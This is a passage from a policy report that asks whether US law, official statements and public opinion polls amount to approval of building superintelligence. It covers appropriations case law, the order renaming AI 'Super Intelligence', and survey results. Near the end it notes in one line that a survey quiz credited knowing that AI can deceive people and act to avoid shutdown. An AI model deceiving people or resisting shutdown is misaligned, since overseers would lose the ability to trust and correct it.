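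In *Ex parte Mitsuye Endo* (1944), Justice William O. Douglas agreed that Congress can ratify an action by paying for it, but wrote that the appropriation "must plainly show a purpose to bestow the precise authority which is claimed." Congress had given the agency that detained Endo a lump sum for its whole program, with nothing set aside for detaining loyal citizens. Members could have wanted to support the evacuees without approving everything the agency did to them. The Court ordered Endo's release.

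Douglas did accept that Congress had ratified an earlier part of the program in March 1942, when it passed a law making it a crime to disobey the Army's restrictions in military areas. But Congress had approved those restrictions as a protection against spying and sabotage, and he refused to extend that approval to the later step of detaining a woman whom nobody suspected of either.

*Greene v. McElroy* (1959) involved William Greene, an engineer who managed a company that made military equipment. He lost his security clearance, and then his job, partly because of statements from informants he never had a chance to question. The government pointed out that Congress had funded one part of the clearance program. The Court held that this kind of acquiescence wasn't enough when a procedure might violate constitutional rights, and that the president or Congress had to authorize the procedure explicitly.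 Chief Justice Earl Warren argued, partly on democratic grounds, that officials are more likely to think carefully about a decision when they have to make it explicitly.

The third case, *TVA v. Hill* (1978), concerned the Tellico Dam. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had nearly finished the dam when a biologist discovered a fish called the snail darter in the river. Completing the dam would have destroyed the fish's habitat, which the Endangered Species Act prohibited. Congress knew about the fish and kept funding the dam, and its appropriations committees wrote in their reports that the work should continue. The Court stopped the dam anyway. It held that a general appropriation for the Authority did not repeal the Endangered Species Act, and that a committee report could not.

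Congress then made its approval explicit in a 1979 spending act that exempted the Tellico Dam from the species law. President Carter signed the act, and the Authority closed the gates. Congress can therefore approve a controversial project through a spending law if the text is clear enough, but it can also do so with little thought. The House first accepted the exemption in under a minute, before most members could have known what was in it. The exemption was clear enough for a court, but that House vote fell short on adequate information, one of the five parts of the yardstick used here.

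The two groups of cases differ mostly in what was at stake. Judges have let general funding settle questions of administration, but they have demanded clear words when the government wanted to lock up a citizen, take away someone's livelihood or override an existing law. Scharpf's stricter standard for high-stakes policies follows the same pattern, and it would apply to superintelligence if the danger is even a fraction of what Sanders believes.

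### When Congress is silent

Courts have also had to decide what it means when Congress neither funds nor forbids something. The usual starting point is Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the 1952 steel seizure case. Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* summarizes his three categories. A president has the most power when acting with authorization from Congress and the least when acting against its will. The middle category is a "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson thought that in practice a passive Congress might sometimes enable a president to act there.

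In his *Youngstown* concurrence, Jackson noted that the government admitted Congress had not authorized Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Congress had not been silent either, because it had already adopted three statutory policies that were inconsistent with the seizure.

Trump's AI policies fall into more than one of these categories. When he spends money that Congress provided for AI research, he has its authorization. His campaign against state AI laws is harder to classify. A state could argue that the Senate's 99–1 vote against a moratorium on those laws shows that Congress did not want them blocked. The administration could answer that declining to pass a moratorium does not make it illegal to challenge a state law in court.

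*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) is the strongest case for treating silence as approval. To free American hostages in Iran, President Carter had agreed to take claims against Iran out of American courts and send them to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm that said Iran owed it more than $3 million, objected. The Court found no statute that specifically allowed the president to suspend such lawsuits. It upheld the suspension anyway, partly because Congress had passed related laws and had long accepted that presidents settle claims against foreign governments, as they had done since 1799. Frontier AI has no comparable history, and the justices stressed that their decision was narrow.

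In recent years the Court has moved toward requiring clear words from Congress, at least on large matters. Under the major questions doctrine, judges hesitate to read a major power into a vague statute. The Court used this reasoning in 2023 to stop President Biden from canceling $430 billion of student debt.

The Supreme Court considered the major questions doctrine again on February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Trump had used a 1977 emergency law to impose tariffs on imports from every trading partner. The law let him "regulate" imports but did not mention tariffs, and the Court ruled 6–3 that it did not authorize them. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for them that the president had to "point to clear congressional authorization", and that neither emergencies nor foreign affairs excused him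 from doing so here. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. The government had also cited *Dames & Moore*, but the Court set it aside as a very narrow case that did not involve tariffs.

The doctrine would not necessarily favor critics of the AI race. A president who tried to halt frontier development under an old, vague statute would need the same clear authorization as one who claimed a new power to promote it.

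### The money Congress has voted for AI

The clearest AI appropriations are in the 2025 reconciliation law, the tax and spending act from which the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. The Senate passed this one 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and the House agreed 218–214. In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) highlight section 50404, which gave the Energy Department $150 million for "transformational artificial intelligence models". The law also includes several military AI items.

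AI is harder to find in the regular spending laws, because agencies often pay for it out of larger budgets. The National Science Foundation, for example, received about $8.8 billion in fiscal 2026 (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). The foundation has funded AI research for decades, but it also funds biology, mathematics and many other fields.

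| Money | What it is for | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million | AI models for science at the Energy Department | Congress, 2025 reconciliation law |
| $450 million | Autonomy and AI in naval shipbuilding | Congress, same law |
| $250 million | AI work at Cyber Command | Congress, same law |
| $145 million | AI for one-way attack drones and naval systems | Congress, same law |
| About $8.8 billion | Everything the National Science Foundation does in fiscal 2026 | Congress, regular appropriations |
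| $293 million | Research awards under the Genesis Mission | Energy Department, March 2026 |
| More than $5 billion | Wider commitments to the Genesis Mission | More than 15 agencies, July 2026 |
| $6.2 billion | Drones and defenses against them in fiscal 2027 | Senate committee draft, not yet law |

The two Genesis figures come from agency announcements, not votes. Darío Gil, the official who leads Genesis, said in April that Congress had given the mission "fantastic support" and that it would need more, particularly for supercomputers (Liu).

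The last row comes from *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of a $1.07 trillion draft bill that also contains the line for Army pay. The bill includes an additional $3 billion for a Pentagon group that works on autonomous systems, such as drones, many of which use AI. Neither chamber had passed this version of the bill when the committee released it.

Even money that Congress has approved may sit unused for a long time. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its statement that almost a year after the 2025 law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of its money from that law.

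### Putting one line through the Endo test

Section 50404 is the best candidate for ratification because it is in the text of a law and names AI. Under Douglas's standard, the appropriation must plainly show that Congress meant to grant the precise authority in question, so whether Section 50404 qualifies depends on what someone claims Congress approved.

The section easily supports the claim that the Energy Department may work with companies and universities to prepare large scientific datasets and build AI models from them. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, it directs the department to do this, with uses such as designing more efficient chips and developing new energy technologies. The money was available only through September 2026, so Congress would have to vote again to keep paying for the work.

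Section 50404 is weaker evidence that Congress ratified Trump's Genesis Mission. Congress passed the law more than four months before Trump signed the Genesis order, so members could not have been approving something he had already done. In the steamship case, by contrast, Congress mentioned Roosevelt's order in later spending acts. Trump's order also doesn't refer to section 50404, although much of the work seems to overlap. Congress seems to have authorized part of what became the Genesis Mission in advance and left the rest for later budgets.

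The section does not show that Congress approved of private companies building AGI or superintelligence. It does call for "self-improving" AI models, which is the closest any of these spending lines comes to frontier AI, and many researchers think that AI able to improve itself could be a path to superintelligence. But these models are for science and engineering, and a model can improve as it receives new experimental data without surpassing people at nearly everything. If members had meant to approve superintelligence, it would be strange to do it with one adjective in a tax bill and $150 million, about half of one percent of the estimated cost of OpenAI's Abilene campus.

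### Legal power is not public permission

These cases can show only a limited amount about AI, because in each an official had done something that required legal power, such as canceling a company's rates or holding a citizen in a camp, and the judges had to decide whether he had that power. OpenAI does not need such power to train a model. Even a spending act that approved the Genesis Mission by name would establish only what federal officials may do.

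For the same reason, failing the test doesn't make frontier development illegal or show that the public opposes it. The test is useful here only by analogy. If a lump-sum appropriation to an agency doesn't show that Congress approved a particular act by that agency, it can hardly show that Congress approved the plans of a company it wasn't funding.

One might object that judges are strict because they want to protect individuals from the state and keep each branch of government within its powers. A voter deciding whether Congress supports a policy does not need such strict rules.

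### What informed legislators approve

Justice Owen Roberts made this objection in *Endo* itself. He agreed that Endo should go free, because he thought her detention was unconstitutional, but he rejected Douglas's account of what Congress had done. Members had received the reports, heard the testimony and had access to the published rules before they funded the program. Roberts considered that ratification, and he thought it unreasonable to demand a separate budget item for every part of a program. Three years earlier, he had written the opinion in the grazing case, where repeated funding with full knowledge had counted as ratification.

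Roberts was surely right as a matter of politics. A representative who funded the camps year after year, knowing how they worked, shared responsibility for them. The same goes for members who knowingly fund AI. Congress sometimes uses its control of money to make real decisions about technology. In 1993 it canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it. In 2003 it cut off funding for a Pentagon program for searching through personal data. Trump asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation by more than half in fiscal 2026, and it refused. If members can stop a program by withholding money and choose to continue it, that choice is a kind of approval, regardless of how a court would treat it.

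The argument is weaker when the money is a small part of a large bill. The Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in *Myers v. United States* (1926). Earlier presidents had signed laws that limited their power to remove officials, including one attached to a spending act. The Court refused to treat their signatures as agreement with those limits, because they could have signed the laws for their other benefits. By the same reasoning, a senator who votes for a trillion-dollar defense bill because soldiers need to be paid should not be taken to endorse every policy it funds.

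But even a separate, well-informed vote on every AI line would leave private development mostly untouched. Canceling the super collider's funding ended the project because nobody else was going to pay for it. If Congress canceled every AI line in the table, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could still train models with investors' money. In the river town, the council can stop a public bridge by refusing to fund it, but striking the surveyor's fee from the roads budget won't stop a bridge that a company is building with its own money.

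Congress could address the question more directly with a rider, a condition attached to a spending bill. A rider might, for example, prohibit agencies from buying anything from a company trying to build superintelligence. Members would then have to take a position on superintelligence to vote on the rider, although a company that did not need federal contracts could ignore it.

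## Does official support for AI leadership cover superintelligence?

Trump's executive orders, Congress's research laws and federal AI funding all support AI, or American leadership in it. OpenAI and some of its competitors aim more specifically to build AI that surpasses people. A defender of the race can argue that support for AI includes support for superintelligence, because superintelligence would be a kind of AI.

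### Leading a field without building everything in it

Supporting a category of technology doesn't mean supporting everything in it. In 1971 American companies led the world in building airliners, and President Richard Nixon wanted to protect that lead by helping Boeing develop a supersonic one, but Congress cut off the funding. Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration banned civilian supersonic flights over land. Congress had not turned against aviation, and the United States remained a leader in the industry without the aircraft that had seemed to be its future.

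Support for leading in AI therefore implies support for superintelligence only with another premise, such as that America can't lead without building it. This is most plausible if China is about to build superintelligence, since a country with ordinary AI would hardly be ahead of a country with superintelligence. If neither country builds it, though, America can lead without it. Even if that premise is true, a voter who wants to stay ahead of China might reconsider on learning that this means building something its makers may be unable to control.

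The administration has described victory in ways that don't require superintelligence. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said in 2025 that he would judge the race by market share. By his measure, America wins if the world ends up running on American chips and models, and loses if it runs on those of the Chinese company Huawei. Similarly, on the administration's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the winner is whoever builds the largest "ecosystem". A country could win by either measure if it sold enough chips and ordinary models.

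The other possibility is that officials had superintelligence in mind when they backed AI. The best evidence for that is what they wrote and said.

### What the documents of 2025 name

The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the three main executive orders on AI from 2025 or in the AI Action Plan. Congress did use the term "AGI" in December 2025, when it told the Pentagon to set up a committee to plan for it.

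| Document | What it supports | Names AGI or superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14179, January 2025 | "Global AI dominance" | No |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | American leadership in AI innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy | No |
| Order 14363 (Genesis Mission), November 2025 | Using AI to speed up science | No |
| Order 14365 (state laws), December 2025 | American leadership in AI under light national rules | No |
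| Fiscal 2026 defense act, section 1535, December 2025 | Study of advanced AI and planning for its military use | AGI |

In the order on state laws, which GovInfo reproduces, Trump wrote that leadership in AI would promote "dominance across many domains". He meant dominance by the United States, not by an AI, though the wording resembles definitions of superintelligence and could mislead a quick reader. He opened the Genesis order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), by describing a race for "global technology dominance" in developing AI, and then set out a program for scientific research.

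Commentators noticed soon after the Action Plan came out that it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The omission is odd because the plan promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. It also says that people poorly understand how frontier systems work, recommends research on controlling them, and calls for the government to test whether they could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

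The plan may have omitted superintelligence because its writers thought the subject too speculative or too alarming for a government strategy, or because they disagreed with each other. It would therefore be a mistake to read the omission as opposition. But a company can't cite the plan as official approval for superintelligence, even though it is the longest statement of the policy that is supposed to provide that approval.

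### A commission that asked for AGI by name

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission had been much more direct. Congress created it in 2000 to advise it on relations with China, and congressional leaders of both parties choose its twelve members. The first recommendation in its annual report, published two weeks after Trump's election in November 2024, was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to racing to and acquiring AGI.

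The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second half of that definition matches what this report calls superintelligence. To build such systems, the commission proposed that Congress authorize and fund broad multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also proposed that the defense secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system for determining which orders factories must fill first.

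This recommendation is the best evidence that someone in an official position wanted the United States to build such a system. The bipartisan commission published its advice and explicitly named AGI as the goal. However, it had no power to adopt the program, and Congress has not voted on one. The recommendation is also evidence against the view that the government had already endorsed the goal. If the commission's members had believed that support for AI leadership covered AGI, they would have had little reason to ask Congress to commit the country to AGI separately.

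A year later, Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, as the commission had done with its AGI proposal. The goal of Genesis, however, is scientific discovery. The order doesn't show whether he considered and rejected AGI, so it isn't evidence that he opposed it.

### The order that renamed AI

Superintelligence entered official vocabulary in September 2026, confusingly, as a new name for AI. Trump had already objected to the word "artificial" at the launch of the Action Plan in July 2025, when he said that someone should change the name because the technology was "pure genius". He proposed "superintelligence" in his United Nations speech on September 22, 2026, and then held a vote among his Truth Social followers that covered only the wording, "super intelligence" or "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports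 that "super" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes and that the order that followed cites no other consultation.

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on September 29. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes its main instruction, which requires the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The executive branch also "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any setting the order covers, including letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump set no deadline for agencies to switch.

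The order applies only as far as the law permits and leaves existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. Trump defined Super Intelligence by citing Congress's 2020 definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. He had used the same definition in Order 14179, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* shows. His policy therefore formally covered the same technology in September 2026 as in January 2025.

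Trump's explanation for the change is more ambitious than the definition. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as writing that frontier systems do much more than imitate human intelligence and increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". This could reasonably be read as praise for machines that surpass people, but it is part of the introduction, and lawyers generally don't let an introduction broaden the instructions that follow it. Those instructions are about terminology, and Jennifer Dickey, a lawyer who advises on AI, described the immediate change as "linguistic" (Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*).

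Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until November 28 to submit draft legislation defining Super Intelligence and to recommend whether to change the references to AI in existing statutes. Only Congress can change those statutes. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has guaranteed that the next Congress won't call AI "SI" unless it is referring to a frontier model that has reached superintelligence or is close to it.

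The drafting matters because replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the National AI Initiative Act would turn a law to promote American leadership in AI into one to promote leadership in Super Intelligence. No member would have voted on whether to build machines that surpass people. If Congress instead kept "AI" for ordinary systems and defined Super Intelligence as something beyond them, its later votes could show what members think about the difference.

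### Why a new name makes approval harder to find

Suppose the council of the river town orders its staff to call every ferry a "super bridge". At the next meeting, it votes unanimously to keep the town's lead in super bridges. The construction company then cites the vote as permission to build a bridge. The council was voting on ferries, so it didn't approve anything new. But the company's claim now sounds plausible, and a resident who reads only the minutes would have trouble seeing what was wrong with it.

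Federal documents have changed in a similar way. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has had a web page on AI since June 2017. The page is now titled *Super intelligence* and describes the agency's "super intelligence efforts", such as testing and writing guidelines. The administration's AI website has also changed its name, and it describes the July 2025 order on data center permits as being about the buildings "that power Super Intelligence". Trump did not use that phrase when he signed the order.

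According to Inside the Suits, the White House fact sheet on the order also used the new term for the Biden administration's policies, calling them "SI policies". Writing "SI" therefore does not by itself turn support for AI into support for superintelligence, because if it did, the Biden administration would have had a superintelligence policy too.

Another problem is that the order requires officials to use the term whatever they believe. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". When the Energy Department announces awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", its wording shows that it is obeying the order but reveals very little about its goals. Giella found that half of the 12 projects in that announcement still had "AI" in their names.

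Others use the capitalized term for something more powerful. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, renamed its AI program in November, but not to follow the order's definition. The foundation's Samuel Hammond uses "Super Intelligence" for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects and may soon surpass people at every mental task, which excludes chess engines and spam filters (Hammond, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*). An official and a think tank could therefore both call for American leadership in Super Intelligence but want different things.

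The administration's website declares that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win it, but the wording doesn't make clear which meaning of the term applies. Under the order's definition, the goal is to win a race for systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which most members of Congress would probably support. Many of the same members might hesitate if the term has its usual technical meaning, because America would then be trying to build machines that far exceed the best people in nearly every field.

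### "Whoever wins superintelligence wins"

Trump's statements have the same ambiguity. His United Nations line about winning superintelligence could mean winning in AI generally, because he introduced "superintelligence" as his name for AI in the same speech. It is also natural to hear the line as an alarming goal, with a president telling the world's governments that the first country to build a superhuman machine would prevail. The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that advances in SI offered economic growth and scientific discovery, and warned against new international bodies that might hold back innovation. Nearly all of his remarks would make sense in a speech about AI in general.

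Trump's later remarks clarify his use of "superintelligence" a little. On November 6, just after the midterms, he posted that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)" and would work with states that wanted to become rich "by having them". "Them" probably meant data centers, since states can't have several superintelligences. In an interview broadcast two days later, he said that China's president was "all in to SI, as I call it", using the term as his label for AI.

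His remark on December 4 is harder to explain that way. After repeating that the technology was super rather than artificial, he added, according to Giella, that it might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care. He seems to have been thinking about how powerful the systems may become. Of the four statements, this is the one in which he most plausibly meant superintelligence, but it is also the least enthusiastic and therefore the weakest endorsement.

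### What the leaders knew

The strongest argument that official support covers superintelligence is that leaders who help a project after hearing its purpose have approved that purpose, whether or not they name it. Developers have been open about their aims for years. OpenAI's 2018 charter makes AGI its mission, and in 2025 Meta named a division after superintelligence. At the Stargate launch, Masayoshi Son predicted both AGI and superintelligence with Trump standing beside him, and Trump answered, "Fantastic." Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read "AI 2027", a scenario in which companies soon build superintelligence. The administration continued to meet with the companies and help them find land and power, and it signed an accord with them.

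This is a serious argument, because ignorance would have been the best excuse. Under American agency law, the law of acting on someone else's behalf, approving an act afterwards doesn't ordinarily bind people who didn't know the material facts (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency*, 2006). Trump and Vance knew what the companies were aiming at, so they can't claim that the companies hid it from them.

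The same body of law, however, limits what an agent may infer from an instruction. An agent can do what the principal asked for and whatever is needed to achieve the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. AI companies aren't the government's agents, so the rule doesn't bind them, but it is a sensible way to read anyone's approval. Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor to redo the kitchen, and when the contractor mentions that he'd like to add a tower someday, the homeowner says "Fantastic." A reasonable contractor would ask again before starting to build it, and he would want a clearer answer for a larger tower.

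It also matters whether officials believed what the companies told them. In August 2025 Sacks wrote that predictions of a rapid jump to a "godlike superintelligence" had been wrong, and that several companies were instead competing at a similar level. Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had effectively been disproved. Both were among the people most responsible for the Action Plan and for explaining it. If officials backed AI companies without believing that superintelligence was a realistic prospect, their support did not cover building it. If it begins to look achievable, the companies ought to return to the government and ask for that support.

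Vice President Vance seems to have taken the possibility more seriously than Sacks did, but he hadn't reached a decision. Douthat asked whether the government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. His answer suggests that the government had not settled on a policy.

The advisers' doubts are harder to defend now. Hammond points out that frontier models, which struggled with basic arithmetic in 2023, now make mathematical discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal in an afternoon. An official who backs the same companies today can't easily claim to share those doubts, so the case that official support covers superintelligence is stronger for the fall of 2026 than for 2025. Trump quite likely now wants American companies to get to superintelligence before Chinese ones, if anyone is going to get there. But that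 doesn't change what his advisers meant by the Action Plan, or what members of Congress meant when they voted for research money and chip factories.

Any official who wants superintelligence could make that clear by saying that the United States should build AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field. The commission came close to saying this in 2024, when it named the technology, defined it, and asked Congress for a program.

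## What do opinion polls say about rapid AI development?

Polls measure public opinion on the AI race more directly than elections or votes in Congress do. They have found that Americans lean toward slower development rather than having companies build AI as fast as possible, which makes it harder to argue that the race has public support even without a vote. However, the answers shift with the wording, and people who cite polls often conflate four questions: how fast AI should develop, whether the government should regulate it, whether anyone should build superintelligence, and how much it matters to stay ahead of China.

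### Who is asking

Three of the most useful surveys come from pollsters that don't campaign on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey by AP-NORC, a polling center that the Associated Press runs with a research organization at the University of Chicago. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) report the other two.

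Two advocacy groups have asked more detailed questions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, commissioned the survey in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation. Such groups can run honest polls, but they choose the questions and which answers to publicize.

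| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Does the sponsor campaign on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | September 29–October 5, 2025 | 2,000 adults, by text message and online panel | Yes |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters who had volunteered for online panels | Yes |
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28, 2026 | 3,488 adults from its national panel | No |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel | No |
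| Quinnipiac University | September 24–27, 2026 | 1,202 adults | No |

### Speed

AP-NORC asked whether AI in the United States is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Labow reports that 64 percent chose "too quickly" and 8 percent "too slowly". Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) thought the pace was too fast.

Other pollsters got similar results. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) polled 6,594 people through online panels and found that 57 percent thought AI was moving too fast and 2 percent too slowly. In May, 71 percent said "too fast" in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which half of voters gave that answer. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those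 least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 6 in 10 voters said "too quickly" when asked about the *use* of AI rather than its development. The size of the majority is uncertain, but hardly anyone wants AI to go faster.

People who say AI is developing "too fast" are objecting to its current pace, but that answer doesn't show what they want done about it. They may still look forward to what AI will bring. In the Blue Rose survey, slightly more people were optimistic about the future development of AI (44 percent) than pessimistic (41 percent).

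Quinnipiac asked a more practical question, giving adults four options for what AI companies should do. Thirty percent said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent said they should slow down. Together, 77 percent favored slowing or stopping, but fewer than a third chose stopping, even though that option included a safety reason.

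Support for a pause on AI research appears to depend partly on how the question is worded. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about a pause in several ways and found 58 to 61 percent in favor. Rethink Priorities, a research group, used wording it considered more neutral and estimated support at 51 percent, with 25 percent opposed.

### Regulation

Support for regulation is broader still. In Quinnipiac's survey, 86 percent of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll found 74 percent of voters in favor of regulation by a bipartisan government agency (MediaPost's *Poll* (2026)), and Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found nearly two-thirds in favor of some kind of government regulation. When the AI Policy Institute tested eight versions of a question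 about federal oversight, support ranged from 59 percent for national security testing of the most capable models to 78 percent for mandatory standards when the only alternative was no regulation.

Many of the same voters doubt that the government would regulate AI well. In the Fox News poll on the use of AI, 63 percent lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it properly. A separate Fox News poll in May 2026 found that nearly 8 in 10 voters thought government action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent, but slightly more voters assigned a great deal of responsibility to the tech industry (54 percent) than to the federal government (51 percent).

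Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), a poll of registered voters published on September 29, found that 71 percent prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Quinnipiac doesn't campaign on AI, so it is a respectable source for the figure. But people who prefer such candidates may still base their vote on other issues. "Guardrails" is also vague, and could mean parental controls on chatbots to one voter and a halt to frontier training to another.

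### Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's survey is the most detailed on this question. The pollsters first gave people a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The description gave examples of what these systems might do, including designing even better AI, and said that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

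The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) emphasizes that 64 percent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits that figure into 30 percent who said never and 34 percent who would allow it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Only 5 percent wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. A clear majority therefore opposed building superintelligence under current conditions, but the survey doesn't show majority support for a permanent ban.

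About two-thirds of respondents thought solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 59 percent thought the same of competing with other countries. Respondents also tended to agree with whatever regulatory approach the pollsters offered. "Slow, heavily regulated" development was the most popular, followed by regulation like that of pharmaceuticals and then like that of software, though drug companies face far stricter testing than software companies.

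The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe. Support depended heavily on the alternative offered. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21. An advocate could therefore truthfully report that either 63 or 21 percent of voters chose the same ban.

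In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, though only 21 percent preferred a similar ban over standards. People often agree with statements that pollsters read to them, which probably inflated the 82 percent figure. A more sensible explanation is that the standards option included measures to stop AI from evading human control, so voters may have thought it would deal with the danger without a ban.

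Years before most people had used a chatbot, Zhang (2019) found only mixed support among Americans for developing "high-level machine intelligence." *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. By then Trump had been calling ordinary AI "super intelligence" for a month, so a few of those voters may have had chatbots in mind.

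### The race with China

Americans' enthusiasm for winning the AI race varies widely with the question asked. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes the poll that provides the widest contrast, a Fox News survey of registered voters from December 2025. *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives the Quinnipiac figure, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the AP-NORC figure.

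| Pollster | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | The importance of staying ahead of China in AI | 69% thought it important |
| Pew Research Center | The importance of the US being the world's leader in developing AI | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| AP-NORC | Competing with China as a priority for the government's approach to AI | Slightly under half extremely or very important |
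| Fox News | A choice between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |

Only the Fox question presented a trade-off. People can easily call leadership important when they aren't asked to give anything up for it. The Fox wording is also slanted, since few people will object to being careful, but Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a similar result from April 2026. When forced to choose, most voters preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead.

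The Quinnipiac survey allows a better test because the same people answered both questions. It found that 77 percent want companies to slow or stop and 69 percent think it important to stay ahead of China. At least 46 percent of adults (77 + 69 − 100) must therefore hold both views. That is two-thirds of those who think staying ahead is important, so most of the 69 percent should not be counted as support for speed.

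People can consistently want America to slow down and keep its lead if it is well ahead, if China would agree to slow down too, or if leadership means something other than building the most powerful model first. A defender might reply that these people are inconsistent because a country can't do both, and some of them probably haven't thought it through. Claims Journal noted that it was unclear how people ranked competition with China against safety, so the survey doesn't show what they would want if they had to choose.

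Pew's results suggest that most Americans don't assume the United States has a comfortable lead in AI. Thirty-six percent thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Americans are also more divided over the importance of leading than over the importance of safety. Leading was extremely or very important to 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats, and to 56 percent of people aged 65 and over and 26 percent of those under 30.

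### How firmly people hold these views

Political scientists have known since the 1960s that many people answer survey questions about subjects they have hardly considered. In an experiment from the late 1970s, researchers asked Cincinnati residents about a Public Affairs Act that didn't exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Most people have heard of AI, but few have thought about licensing regimes or thresholds for frontier models.

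One sign of weak opinions is that small changes in question format produce large changes in the answers. In the Quinnipiac poll of late September, 42 percent of registered voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 29 percent thought Republicans would. In an AP-NORC poll the same month, Labow reports, 23 percent of adults trusted Democrats more on AI and 21 percent trusted Republicans more. The samples were different, but the main reason for the gap is probably that 39 percent told AP-NORC they trusted neither party, while Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 16 percent had no opinion on AI, compared with 4 to 6 percent on the other six issues, such as health care and immigration.

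The general preference for caution seems firmer. A University of Maryland survey gave people arguments for and against regulation before asking what they wanted. Respondents found many of the arguments persuasive, but 79 percent still favored requiring AI decision-making programs to pass a government test before use, compared with 81 percent in 2024.

The Future of Life Institute found that people who knew more about AI were more worried. Among those who scored highest on a quiz about AI's current abilities, 79 percent considered possible human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of the lowest scorers. This is evidence against the idea that only ignorance makes people cautious, but it is weaker than it seems because the quiz favored people who were already worried. It gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid shutdown.

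### How much they care

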